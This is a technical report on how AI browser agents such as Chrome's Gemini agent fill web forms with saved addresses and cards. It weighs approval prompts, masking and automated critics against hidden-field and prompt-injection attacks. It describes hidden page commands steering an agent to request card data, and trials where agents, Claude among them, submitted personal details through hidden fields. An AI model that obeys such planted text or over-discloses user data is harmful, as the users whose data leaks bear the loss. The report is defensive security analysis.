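Chrome's version, ActorFormFillingService, connects autofill to the browser agent in Gemini in Chrome, Google's AI assistant, which is known internally as Glic. Chromium's *[M143] Create stub for ActorFormFillingService* (2025) introduced the service in November as a stub whose two functions were still empty. In a copy from the same month, Chromium's code for carrying out the agent's actions covers clicking, typing, scrolling and signing in, but not filling a form from saved data. By June 2026 the agent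 was retrieving autofill suggestions and writing them into forms, according to Dinsan's *Chromium Merges Fix for Form-Filling Failures in Chrome’s Gemini Agent*.

### From request to filled form

The November outline and the later code give this sequence:

1. The agent names the kind of data it wants and points to one or more fields in the form. It can make several requests at once, for example for an address and a card.
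2. The service looks for saved entries that fit. It gives each suggestion an identification number, a title, some details and sometimes an icon. If autofill isn't available on the page, the form has gone, or nothing suitable is saved, the service returns an error.
3. Chrome shows the suggestions to the user in a dialog, and the user selects one.
4. The selection goes back to the service as an identification number. The service has kept the suggestions it prepared, so it can look up the right entry and fill the form.

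The selection contains no address or card number. One problem remained in November, because Chrome doesn't have the security code for every saved card. A note in the source code suggests letting the user supply the missing security code along with the selection. This would keep it from the model, which would see it if the user typed it into the chat.

The service must then check whether the fill worked. In Chromium's 2025 tests for this step, a fill succeeds only when the browser has filled every field on a list. A preview doesn't count, and filling one field out of two produces an error. There is a time limit, which pauses while Chrome fetches the card's details, presumably because the user may have to verify their identity first. The result is either success or an error and contains none of the data.

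Whether the user chooses which data to fill in depends on the code around the service. In the November outline, the filling function accepts any valid ID number and cannot check that a person chose it. Chromium's interface for agent tasks, in a copy from June 2026, includes a function that shows the suggestions dialog and waits for a response. A Chromium file listing from August still includes the code that handles events in this dialog, so Google had not dropped the selection step by then.

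### What the model sees before and after

Before the fill, the model gets an observation of the tab. In the November 2025 code, this includes a screenshot, a structured description of the page called annotated page content, and the web addresses and some metadata of the page's frames. Chromium's tests show that autofill labels each form field in the description with its section and a broad category of data. The model can therefore tell that a field is for card details without seeing any saved card.

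Chrome sends the titles and details of autofill suggestions to the Gemini panel, where the user chooses between them, and does not include them in the tab observation. An address suggestion must show at least part of the address so that the user can tell, for example, a home address from a work address.

After the fill, the values are on the page, and the next observation could pass them to the model. Chrome masks some of them. In Chromium's code for the page description, the only reason autofill can give for redacting a field is that it holds sensitive payment data. The description marks such a field as an empty payment field or, if it has a value, as redacted, so the model can see that the card field is filled but not what it contains.

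There is no equivalent reason for addresses. The design keeps a street address from the model only until Chrome fills in the form. After that, the address can appear in the page description like any other text, and if it does, it stays in the model's context for the rest of the task.

Masking the page description doesn't mask the screenshot, and many models can read a card number in a picture. Chromium's *[APC] Redact sensitive payment fields from screenshots using APC* (2026) is a proposed change that would use the page description to find sensitive payment fields and cover them in the screenshot. A reviewer approved it on 22 January, but it is unclear whether Google adopted it. The proposal suggests that screenshots could still show card numbers then, two months after the outline of the filling service.

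Another screenshot method can blank out frames from other sites. This would help at checkouts where the card number box sits in a payment provider's frame, but the method is off by default in the June 2026 copy of Chromium's feature list for the agent. It also wouldn't help on the newsletter page, where every box belongs to the newsletter's own site.

Both kinds of masking can also miss data that the page's scripts copy from a filled field to elsewhere on the page, such as an order summary. The redaction code deals with form fields, so it probably wouldn't recognise the copy as payment data. Honest shops usually show only a card's last four digits, but they often repeat the full delivery address.

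### Approving a section, not a field

Autofill groups related fields into sections, and the service handles one or more of these sections together as what the developers call an "actor form". The agent identifies a section by pointing to any field in it. When shopping, for example, an agent can have a delivery address filled in without listing the street, city and postal code fields.

It also means that a request can cover more than the field the agent pointed to. In the November outline, the information prepared for the dialog contains the kind of data and the suggestions, but not the names of the fields or the site. A dialog with only this information could show the user which address they were about to use, but not how much of it the page would receive. Chrome may get the missing details some other way, and a later version of the service could fill less than a whole section.

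There seems to be no published test of whether Chrome's agent fills a hidden field in an approved section. The code suggests that it usually would. The tests for the filling step listen for an event from autofill's ordinary form manager, so the agent's fills appear to run through the same code as fills started by a person and would treat hidden fields the same way.

An older version of Chromium's filling code could skip fields that cannot take keyboard focus. It made an exception for drop-down menus because some sites hide the real menu and display a more attractive one in its place. According to Chromium's developer guide, hiding a field with the display or visibility property prevents it from taking focus. Making it transparent or moving it off the screen normally does not.

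This explains why Lin and colleagues, and later Fu and Wang, found that Chromium-based browsers skipped some hidden fields and filled others. Google may have tightened the rule since then, but the agent's interface doesn't add a visibility check.

### The newsletter form

Suppose the agent on the gardening newsletter's page decides to fill the email box with saved data. It requests address data, which in Chrome includes the email address, and points to the email box. If the user picks an entry to supply the email address, Chrome can also fill the street address and postal code boxes, as it can when a person fills the form. Chrome would probably also fill a transparent phone number box in the same section.

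The model could detect the problem in advance, because the page description labels the three fields as one section. If it had the email address, it could also avoid the problem by typing the address itself. Typing exposes the address to the model, but in this case it releases less data to the newsletter than letting the browser fill the form, which is meant to protect the data.

The card is better protected, because the agent must request card data separately before Chrome suggests any. The user then sees a card suggestion during a newsletter sign-up, which should look odd. But the agent can put both requests into one dialog, so a user in a hurry could approve them together.

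The table shows who could read each value if the user selected both an address and a card.

| Field | The agent's model, in later observations | The newsletter's scripts |
|---|---|---|
| email | yes | yes |
| street-address | yes | yes |
| postal-code | yes | yes |
| cc-number | masked in the page description, possibly visible in screenshots | yes |
| cc-exp | masked if Chrome counts it as sensitive payment data | yes |

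### Clicking before filling

The June 2026 change that Dinsan described makes the agent click the first field to be filled before Chrome writes anything. Previously, the agent's form-filling tool wrote the suggestions straight into the page. This sometimes failed because autofill relied on an outdated record of the form, and a field could be invisible or unable to take focus when the tool tried to fill it.

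The click focuses the field and makes autofill read the form again. It can also reveal fields that the page hides until someone clicks, as when a checkout's single address line expands into five boxes. For honest sites, this is a simple fix, and it makes the agent fill in the form more as a person would.

It could also help a dishonest site. A page's scripts can respond to a click by showing or adding fields, and reading the form again would bring those fields into autofill's record. The risk depends on whether the click comes before or after the user selects a suggestion, which Dinsan's account doesn't specify. If it comes before, Chrome could tell the user about the expanded form. If it comes after, the form could grow once the user has already approved the fill, which is the problem Chrome's security team raised about refills in the autofill event.

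When Dinsan wrote, the change was in Chromium's source code but switched off for ordinary users, behind a flag called GlicActorAutofillPreClick. The agent's main feature list from that month doesn't include the flag, though developers can define flags in other files. The change's later status is unclear, and Google sometimes abandons such experiments.

### Signing in without the password

Chrome's agent can also sign in to a site with a login from Google Password Manager. In the November 2025 code, the model's request to sign in contains only the number of the browser tab, with no field, username or password. Chrome finds suitable logins, shows them in a separate dialog, and enters the one the user selects, so the password doesn't have to pass through the model.

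The user may not have to select a login every time. An undated copy of Chromium's feature list has two settings for this, both on by default. One enables the sign-in dialogs, and the other lets Chrome remember the permission a user has given. Remembering permission means fewer interruptions on a site the user visits often, but it also removes a chance to notice that the agent is signing in for no good reason.

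1Password offers something similar for agents that run in a remote browser. Its Secure Agentic Autofill, announced in October 2025, first worked with Browserbase's cloud browsers. When the agent needs to log in, 1Password asks the user to approve the request on their own device. It then sends the login to the remote browser over an encrypted connection and enters it there, without giving it to the language model. A new cloud browser needs this because it has no saved logins of its own, a problem Chrome's agent doesn't have.

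Both designs hide the password from the model. They can also use the password manager's usual site matching, so an agent that requests a bank password on a lookalike page should get nothing, even if the page fools the agent.

A saved card, unlike a saved password, isn't tied to a particular site, so the success of agent sign-in is weak evidence that the same approach will keep cards safe.

Even for passwords, hiding the value doesn't prevent every misuse. Once signed in, an agent can do whatever the account allows, such as reading the order history, without ever seeing the password. In March 2026 the security company Zenity reported that an attacker who gains control of a browser agent may be able to misuse the user's password manager through it.

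### Hidden from the model but sent to the site

The main objection to browser-mediated filling is that the site still gets the data. If Comet had used a service like Chrome's in Guardio's fake Walmart shop, it would have requested a card for the checkout, and the browser would have shown the user their saved cards. A user who wanted the watch would probably have picked one. The scammer would then have received the card number, as in Guardio's test, although the language model would never have seen it. The only new safeguard is the selection dialog, which helps only if the user realises that the shop is fake.

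Keeping the card number from the model blocks some prompt injection attacks but not others. If a page contains a hidden command to post the user's card number in a public comment, a model that has never received the number can't obey. But the command could instead tell the agent to request a card for a form on the attacker's page. The model doesn't need to know the number to do that, and Chrome would prepare the suggestions as usual.

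Hiding the value helps against the kind of leak between pages that GapLeak exposed. If an agent pays for a flight and the card number enters its context, a later form can get the agent to enter it without a new autofill request. If the browser fills the number and then masks it, the number stays out of the agent's context, so the agent would have to make another request, which the user would see. The masking has to cover screenshots too, and it does not protect the address that Chrome filled on the same page.

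Letting the browser fill the form also keeps the card number out of any records the agent's developer has. Developers often store what their models read and write, and a number that never reaches the model can't appear in those records. This helps even when the shop is honest.

The design doesn't protect data that the agent types itself. Chrome's typing action accepts any text the model supplies, and in the November 2025 code the action itself doesn't distinguish a card number from a search term. In the shoe-shop experiment, the three agents that gave away Sarah's details took them from an earlier chat. Browser-mediated filling wouldn't have prevented this unless the user had known to save the details in the browser and leave them out of the chat.

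Hiding the data from the model seems unlikely to make it much worse at judging whether to release it. To decide whether a newsletter needs a card, the model has to know that the box is for a card number, but it doesn't need the digits, and autofill's labels already provide that information. However, the service has no rule for refusing a fill that the task doesn't need. It will prepare a card for the newsletter as readily as for an airline, and leave the decision to the user.

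## Asking the user for approval

An approval prompt pauses an agent until the user either allows its action or carries it out themselves. In Chrome's suggestion dialog, for example, the user picks an address or card before the browser fills it in. Agents can also pause earlier or later. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats plan previews, confirmation of single steps and user takeover as separate tools, and recommends that developers decide explicitly how to supervise each kind of action, such as payments or outgoing messages.

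### Four moments for a prompt

| Moment | What the user can see | What a refusal can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The request and perhaps a plan, but not the form | Everything, if the plan reveals a problem |
| Before entering a site | The site's address | Any disclosure to that site |
| Before data is released | The fields and values, if the prompt lists them | The site receiving the data |
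| Before submission or payment | The completed form | A payment, and disclosure to a site that waits for the button |

The agent usually hasn't opened the form before the task starts, so its plan for the gardening newsletter might only be to visit the site, enter the email address and subscribe. A user who approves this plan has neither agreed to share a card number nor ruled it out.

Approval given in advance can also remove a later check. In a training example from Awadallah and colleagues, the user tells the agent beforehand that it may submit a feedback form, but leaves out one required answer. The agent asks for the answer, enters it word for word and submits the form without asking again. This avoids a needless question when the form is legitimate, but if the form has been manipulated, the same permission could cover fields the user never knew about.

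Asking the user for approval before the agent enters a site helps most against impostor sites. Someone who read the address of Guardio's fake Walmart shop might have noticed that it wasn't Walmart's. The prompt does little in the newsletter example, because the user asked the agent to go there. It also doesn't distinguish between pages on one site, so permission to use a shop can cover both the returns form and the order history.

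Just before the agent releases data, it has the values it plans to enter and the fields they will go in, but the page doesn't have the values yet. This is the last point where a refusal reliably protects the data. A prompt at the submit button comes too late if the page's scripts have already copied the card number. It can also come too late on a form with several steps, because the site may receive the data from each step as the agent completes it.

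### What current agents ask

Gemini in Chrome can pause for the user at several points in a task. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user first reviews a plan and clicks "Start Task". Gemini then aims to ask for confirmation before it submits a web form, sends a message, changes the user's data or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health information. It may ask the user to take over to complete a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. The user does that step in the agent's tab and hands the task back to Gemini.

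Some of these pauses are more dependable than others. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Chrome identifies sensitive sites by checking a list. For purchases, the agent "will try to pause", but Google warns that Gemini could mistakenly complete one without permission. A gardening newsletter is unlikely to be on the list, but submitting its form should still bring up a confirmation. Google doesn't specify whether that confirmation lists the form's contents.

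ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and can't use passwords saved in the user's own browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes three levels of site access. "Always ask", the default, requires the user's permission for each new site. With "Auto approve", ChatGPT checks the web address and prompts the user only if the address seems unsafe. "Always allow" lets ChatGPT open every site, and OpenAI advises against it.

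Even after the user has given it permission to use a site, ChatGPT is supposed to ask again before doing anything that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or account commitment, such as a booking or payment. This requirement might not cover signing up for a free newsletter, even if the form takes a home address.

OpenAI has a more relevant rule for its desktop app. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that ChatGPT explains what sensitive information it will share, where it will go and why. ChatGPT then asks for confirmation immediately before sending the information, even if the user has already approved the site or task. OpenAI says the same requirements apply to site tools, which are functions that a website offers directly to agents, and to other browser tasks. The rule matters for saved data because the app's browser supports autofill, according to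 *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. It would suit the newsletter form well, provided ChatGPT recognises a home address as sensitive.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

- In "Manually approve", formerly "Ask before acting", the classic side panel shows a plan that names the sites Claude will use. Once the user approves it, Claude works within the plan and asks again before sensitive actions. The newer Cowork panel has no plan, and Claude asks before each action instead.
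- In "Automatically approve", the default in the Cowork panel, Claude checks its own actions and asks the user only when needed.
- In "Skip all approvals", formerly "Act without asking", Claude neither pauses nor checks its actions automatically.

The guide also sets limits for every mode. Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information into a website, and it must not make purchases, create accounts or handle sensitive card data at all. If these limits work, Claude should leave the newsletter's card boxes empty and ask the user before entering the home address.

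These limits are hard to reconcile with a mode that never pauses for approval. In the Ghost Field trials, which ran without approvals, Claude submitted personal details from hidden fields. Anthropic may have tightened the limits since then, and they may also depend on Claude's own judgement of what is sensitive.

OpenAI's retired Atlas browser had two other safeguards. It paused on some sensitive sites, such as banks' sites, to make sure the user was watching. It also had a logged-out mode, in which the agent started without the user's cookies and needed specific approval to use an account. Logged-out mode would probably have helped more against GapLeak than having the user watch, because the agent could not have opened the order history without approval.

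Watching an agent seems to help with some kinds of manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which often made them miss actions. Watching also would not reveal a field that the page hides.

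### Is approval at submission too late?

Cheong and colleagues argue that asking the user for approval just before submission would do little against GapLeak. By then the agent has searched the user's private records and entered details from them, so the user is only confirming a form that already looks complete. Refusing also doesn't remove those details from the agent's context. They conclude that users can oversee the agent most effectively by controlling which sources it may open. They did not test this, because their experiments assumed that the user never intervened.

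Research on other tasks supports their concern about asking users to approve finished work. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message or social media post, then showed them an agent's version that contained private information. The agent's version leaked more than the participants' own drafts, but 48% of participants preferred it or thought both were good. The rate of harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in participants' own drafts to 38.4% when counting only those who preferred the agent's version, and to 55.0% when also counting those who liked both.

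*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that many participants checked an agent's final result rather than the steps that led to it. On one task, people working with the agent got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts.

However, a prompt could list every field and value the agent is about to send, including hidden ones, instead of showing the form as it appears on the page. On GapLeak's return form, the user would then see billing details alongside the reason for the return. If the user refused, the agent would still have read the billing page, but the shop's form would not receive the billing details.

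The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives some indirect support for such a list. The researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen a version. They then listed the sensitive items, asked how harmful disclosing each one would be, and used the ratings to measure the leaks. Many participants had accepted disclosures that they considered harmful once they saw them listed.

The case for a complete list rests on reasoning, since no published study appears to have tested one with people whose agent fills in a web form. To stop the leak, the list would have to appear before the agent typed anything into the page, and again at each step of a longer form.

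### What people approve

The closest test is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so an approval prompt that shows only the next action doesn't reveal that the file contains the full rows.

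The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person made twelve decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
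| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better may have helped too. After adjustment, the last version had an estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the one before it, but the plausible range runs from about 20 fewer to 4 more, so the difference could be chance.

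A card number on a newsletter form is easier to spot than the invoice problem because it is visible in the action itself. When the problem was visible in this way, participants approved 7 of 40 unsafe actions with the best version of the prompt and 10 of 40 with the full log. Both versions also quoted an explicit instruction that the action would break. A newsletter subscriber would usually lack that advantage, because people who ask for a newsletter rarely think to tell the agent not to give out their card number.

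In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied requests that go beyond the task without breaking a stated rule. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went further than the user had asked, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

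People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Their decisions varied with the request: 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 35% allowed the agent to read bank transactions. About a third of people were therefore still willing to grant access to financial data even when the request was clearly described.

A second group saw only the actions that an automated reviewer had referred to them. The reviewer referred all seven excessive actions, but the group blocked 53.9% of them and approved the rest.

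A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent later asked about excessive actions, they approved 133 of 199 requests. Overall, this group blocked only 39.6% of the excessive actions.

It is unclear why people with standing rules approved more. Yan compared whole designs rather than single features, and added people to the third group after the initial random assignment. Still, the result is a reason for caution about settings such as "always ask", which postpone the decision until the user is in the middle of a task.

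### Habituation

People who see many similar prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

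Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with automatic checks, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own files, and people may take more care with their own card. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect if repeated prompts wear down attention.

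In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people approve prompts carelessly, because most commands are safe. The difference between the two rates suggests that people examine occasional plans more closely than routine requests, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

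Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

In *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, Harbach (2024) analysed 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome. When websites asked for access to features such as location, notifications, the camera or the microphone, users ignored 42.7% of the permission prompts, dismissed 33.9%, allowed 14.6% and denied 8.8%.

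These figures may not apply to an agent's request for a card. A user who ignores a website's prompt can usually keep reading, and the site doesn't get access. Ignoring an agent's prompt holds up a task the user wants done, which is a reason to click "allow". Harbach also found that users allowed 29.8% of prompts that appeared within five seconds of an interaction with the page, compared with 11.7% of the rest. An agent's prompts come from a task the user started, so people may be inclined to approve them too.

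Users sometimes ignore a prompt for rational reasons rather than out of habituation. Harbach surveyed 25,706 Chrome users straight after their decisions, and most gave at least one rational reason, even for ignoring or dismissing the prompt.

According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), people who learn to ignore one kind of warning may also ignore similar ones, but their attention recovers after a period without them. An agent that asks before every click could therefore make its user less likely to notice the one request that includes a card number.

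### A prompt for the newsletter form

Suppose the newsletter's form also hides a phone number box, and the agent wants to fill every field. A browser could show this prompt before it writes anything into the page:

```text
Check what this site will receive

You asked:  "Sign me up for the gardening newsletter."
Recipient:  https://gardening-news.example

NEEDED FOR THIS TASK
  Email            sam@mail.example

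NOT NEEDED FOR THIS TASK
  Street address   14 Mill Lane
  Postal code      02139
  Card number      ending in 3456
  Expiry date      08/29
  Phone number     555-0142      (hidden on the page)

Sending everything would give this site your home address
and let it try to charge your card.

[ Send email only ]   [ Choose fields ]   [ Cancel ]
```

The sketch follows the design principles that Hossain and colleagues propose. It includes the user's quoted request, the exact data and recipient, a one-sentence description of the combined effect, and the details the user needs to check that description. The browser, not the agent, should supply the recipient and the list of fields, because an agent's summary could leave out the field that matters. If the page adds a field after the user approves the list, the browser should ask again.

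Listing every field also makes the prompt less dependent on detecting hidden ones. A browser may miss that the phone number box is invisible and leave out the "hidden" note, but the phone number would still be on the list. The list has to include values as well as field names, since an agent could put private details into an ordinary comments box. Showing only the last four digits of the card keeps the full number out of any screenshot of the prompt.

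The headings "needed" and "not needed" are the least certain part of the design. The prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested described an action's effect, but not whether it broke the user's instructions. For the newsletter, the user has given no instruction about cards, so a label could alert them to something they hadn't considered. But a model would probably have to determine what the task needs, because the operator's "required" marks don't establish this, and the model could be wrong. Wrongly listing the card as needed could reassure a user who would otherwise have objected.

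The first button sends only the email address, so a hurried click releases the least data. If the site then rejects the form because the postal address is missing, the agent can tell the user. When a form asks only for an email address, and the user has already told the agent to provide it, the browser could skip the prompt and save the user's attention for forms that ask for more. Long forms are harder to handle this way. A medical intake form might need dozens of fields, and a user reading through the list could easily miss the one that doesn't belong.

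## Automatic checks on what the agent sends

Software can compare every field on a long form with the user's request each time, while a person would get tired. But the software needs a rule for what the task requires, and a dishonest operator may be able to influence that rule.

### Chrome's two checks

In December 2025 Google described two automatic checks for Chrome's agent, both meant mainly to counter prompt injection. The model that plans the agent's actions has to read web pages, so a malicious page can influence its plans. According to Parker, Google therefore added a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which vets each proposed action before Chrome carries it out.

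The Critic receives metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. It mainly checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects an action, it sends the planner feedback for a new plan, and after repeated rejections the planner can return control to the user.

The Critic might protect a card on the gardening newsletter's form, depending partly on what the metadata contains, which Parker doesn't specify. The Critic has enough information to reject the action if the metadata shows that the agent is about to enter card data on a newsletter site, but it may not if the metadata shows only that the agent will type some text into the fourth field, without including the text or the field's label.

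The result also depends on how strictly the Critic interprets the user's goal. Filling in a sign-up form serves the goal of signing up, so a lenient Critic could approve every box. To protect the card, the Critic would have to check whether signing up requires one. The Critic is also limited to approving or rejecting an action. If the agent asks Chrome to fill the email box from a saved address entry, a rejection would protect the street address but also withhold the email address.

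Google's other check, Agent Origin Sets, limits the sites an agent can use during a task. A gating function, which is also shielded from web content, sorts the relevant origins into read-only ones, whose pages the agent can read, and read-writable ones, where it can also click and type. If an agent is adding ingredients from a recipe site to a basket at an online grocer, the recipe site could be read-only, but the grocer has to be read-writable. The user's bank would be in neither group, so a hijacked agent couldn't copy an account balance into the grocer's form.

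When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome also requires it to be known and public, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

Origin limits do little when the malicious form is on the site the user chose. The agent must be allowed to type on the newsletter's site to sign up, and all five boxes are on that site. The saved card doesn't come from a website, so limits on reading other origins don't apply to it. GapLeak's product return raises a similar problem if the return form and the order history share the shop's origin.

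The limits could still help if the newsletter required a postal address and the agent went looking for one. If the gating function classified the user's shopping account as irrelevant to the newsletter, the agent couldn't open it to find the address. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) notes that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well the method withstands malicious input.

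### What Google has deployed

Google launched auto browse, the agent in Gemini in Chrome, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Google advertised form filling as one of the agent's uses, and the company's *The new era of browsing* gives the example of completing a form with information from a PDF.

Parker explained that the initial version of the origin limits tracked only the origins the agent could write to. The full design also needs a list of the origins the agent can read, to hide embedded frames from the model if their origins are unrelated to the task.

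Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, run in late January and early February, are consistent with this. Chrome with Gemini read the contents of frames from other origins, as did Claude for Chrome, Comet and Atlas's agent mode. However, the researchers found this by asking for summaries of a page and answers about it, so the results may not reflect the limits that apply during an auto browse task.

By June 2026, Chromium's default settings included checks when the agent moved to another origin and a prompt before it opened a sensitive site. An extra confirmation for every new origin was off by default. According to comments in the code, either Google's server or the user could give this confirmation. A trial mode in which Chrome would query the server but only record the response was also off. Google can change such settings without changing the code, so users' browsers may not have been using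 these defaults.

In the most recent official account, *Future Mode Part 2*, published in August, Berschadski (2026) describes the Critic as part of auto browse but writes that Google is still "extending" site isolation to limit the agent's origins. Two weeks later, Dsilva (2026) announced auto browse for paying subscribers on Android in the United States. The Critic therefore appears to be in use, with the origin limits at least partly in place. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often the Critic stops an agent from filling in an unnecessary field.

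Berschadski also describes data-loss rules that companies can apply to agents in Chrome. The built-in rules block unauthorised transfers of personal and financial data to public language models. They protect company data from the AI services employees use, whereas in the newsletter problem an agent sends data to a website.

### Clearing unsupported fields before submission

Cheong and colleagues built a check for GapLeak, called submission-time verification, that examines the form's contents directly. Just before the agent submits a form, a separate model, GPT-5.5, receives the completed fields and the summary of information that the user provided for the task. It works out which fields are required, for example from the "required" attributes in the page's HTML, and leaves those unchanged. It then clears any optional field whose contents it can't derive from the summary.

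The researchers tested the check with three models in Browser Use. Each model ran ten times in each of the four scenarios, for 120 runs in total, always on the manipulated form with one answer missing from the summary. Across all runs, the over-disclosure score fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the third-party score fell from 43.9% to 1.4%. The table averages each model's results over the four scenarios.

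| Model | Completed the task | Over-disclosure, before and after | Third-party disclosure, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 50.2% → 0% | 68.5% → 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | 42.0% → 3.7% | 53.2% → 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.0% | 5.1% → 0% | 10.0% → 0% |
| All three | 65.0% | 32.4% → 1.2% | 43.9% → 1.4% |

Task success was guaranteed to stay at 65% because a run counts as successful if the required fields are correct, and the check never changes those fields. The success rate therefore doesn't measure whether the check cleared an optional entry that the user wanted. The check is still a clear improvement over the strict instruction in the earlier GapLeak tests, which also lowered task completion.

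All the remaining disclosure came from GPT 5.4, which put private details in required fields. In the job application, for example, it added an employer's name and a job title to the required professional experience field, although neither was in the summary. The check couldn't remove part of the answer without risking the application, so it let the whole answer through.

The check doesn't stop the agent from opening private records. It also comes too late if a site's scripts read each box as the agent types, as does an approval prompt at the submit button. To catch the data in time, the browser would have to run the same comparison before the agent enters anything.

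### If the newsletter marks the card as required

The check's main weakness is that it exempts required fields, and the page's operator chooses which fields to mark as required. Suppose the user asks, "Sign me up for the gardening newsletter with sam@mail.example", and the agent fills all five boxes, taking the other details from saved data. None of the boxes in the example form has the "required" attribute, but the operator can add that one word to each.

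| Field | In the user's request | Form as written | Every box marked "required" |
|---|---|---|---|
| email | yes | kept | kept |
| street-address | no | cleared | kept |
| postal-code | no | cleared | kept |
| cc-number | no | cleared | kept |
| cc-exp | no | cleared | kept |

These outcomes are inferred from the check's published rule, not from an experiment. Cheong and colleagues' manipulated forms had the same required fields as the ordinary ones, so they didn't test what happens when an operator marks extra fields as required.

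A stricter check could stop and ask the user about every unsupported required field. This would catch the newsletter's card box, but it would also interrupt many legitimate tasks. In GapLeak, every form had a required field that couldn't be filled from the summary, such as the order number for a return, so the stricter check would have stopped all 120 runs. A user at the keyboard could easily answer one question about an order number, but if the user has left the agent to work alone, the task could go unfinished.

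The check also depends on what counts as the user's materials. It tests whether the user supplied a piece of information, not whether the task needs it. In GapLeak the two largely coincided because the researchers put only relevant details in the summary. But if a browser treated everything in autofill as supplied by the user, the check would count the saved card as supported and keep it even in an optional box. It would also keep personal details that the user had pasted into the chat, as happened in some Ghost Field trials.

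If the definition is too narrow, the check can clear data that the task needs. If the user had written only "Sign me up for the gardening newsletter" and the agent had taken the email address from autofill, the check would find no support for the address. Because the email box in the example form isn't marked as required, the check would then clear the only field that the newsletter needs.

### Comparing the DOM with the rendered page

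Dos Santos and colleagues propose a different kind of check, in which software, before submitting a form, flags any field that is in the DOM but missing from the rendered page. They leave the design and testing to future work, so there are no results on how many hidden fields the check would catch or how many legitimate forms it would disrupt.

Such a check could apply only to fields that the agent or autofill has filled in, so a page's own hidden inputs, such as the currency of a payment, would not trigger it. It would also work whether the agent or autofill entered the data. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas and Claude for Chrome read hidden elements on the page, while Comet and Chrome with Gemini did not. Even when the agent did not read hidden elements, the browser's autofill could still fill a hidden field.

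The Ghost Field trials show why a simple comparison isn't enough. Some hidden fields had an opacity of 1%, so a check for complete transparency alone would miss them. Others were hidden by clipping, which honest sites use to provide text for screen readers. But the Ghost Field pages also used an attribute that hid the clipped fields from screen readers, so only software reading the DOM could find them.

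A field that is in the DOM but missing from both the screen and the accessibility tree is suspicious, because a legitimate field for screen-reader users has to appear in the accessibility tree. A check could therefore compare the DOM with the screen and the accessibility tree, and clear any field that is missing from both. This may also clear honeypot fields, but that would help honest users, because a site treats anyone who fills one in as a bot.

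Other legitimate forms would be harder to handle. Earlier research on browser autofill found that two-step logins and address forms often hide fields for good reasons. Multi-step forms are a further problem for a check at submission. Some sites hide each completed step but keep its fields in the DOM, then send everything at the end. By then, most of the data the user meant to send would be in hidden fields.

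The browser could avoid this by recording whether each field was visible when it received its value. It would then accept a delivery address from an earlier step but reject a phone number entered into a transparent box. This still wouldn't work for shops that let autofill complete hidden address fields and then display the ones the customer's country needs. For these, the browser could show the user the extra fields instead of clearing them automatically.

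None of this would protect the card on the gardening newsletter's form as written, because all five boxes are visible.

### PrivWeb: filtering what the agent reads

Some checks instead control the information that reaches the agent. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on that hides private data on a page before the agent receives the page's DOM or screenshot. A small language model on the user's computer finds the data, and the add-on removes it from the agent's copy of the page.

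PrivWeb withholds private data by default and lets the user allow access. It pauses the task for financial information, identity numbers, online accounts and email addresses. For names, postal addresses and phone numbers, it only shows a notice in a side panel. This ranking doesn't suit the newsletter well, since the site needs only the email address.

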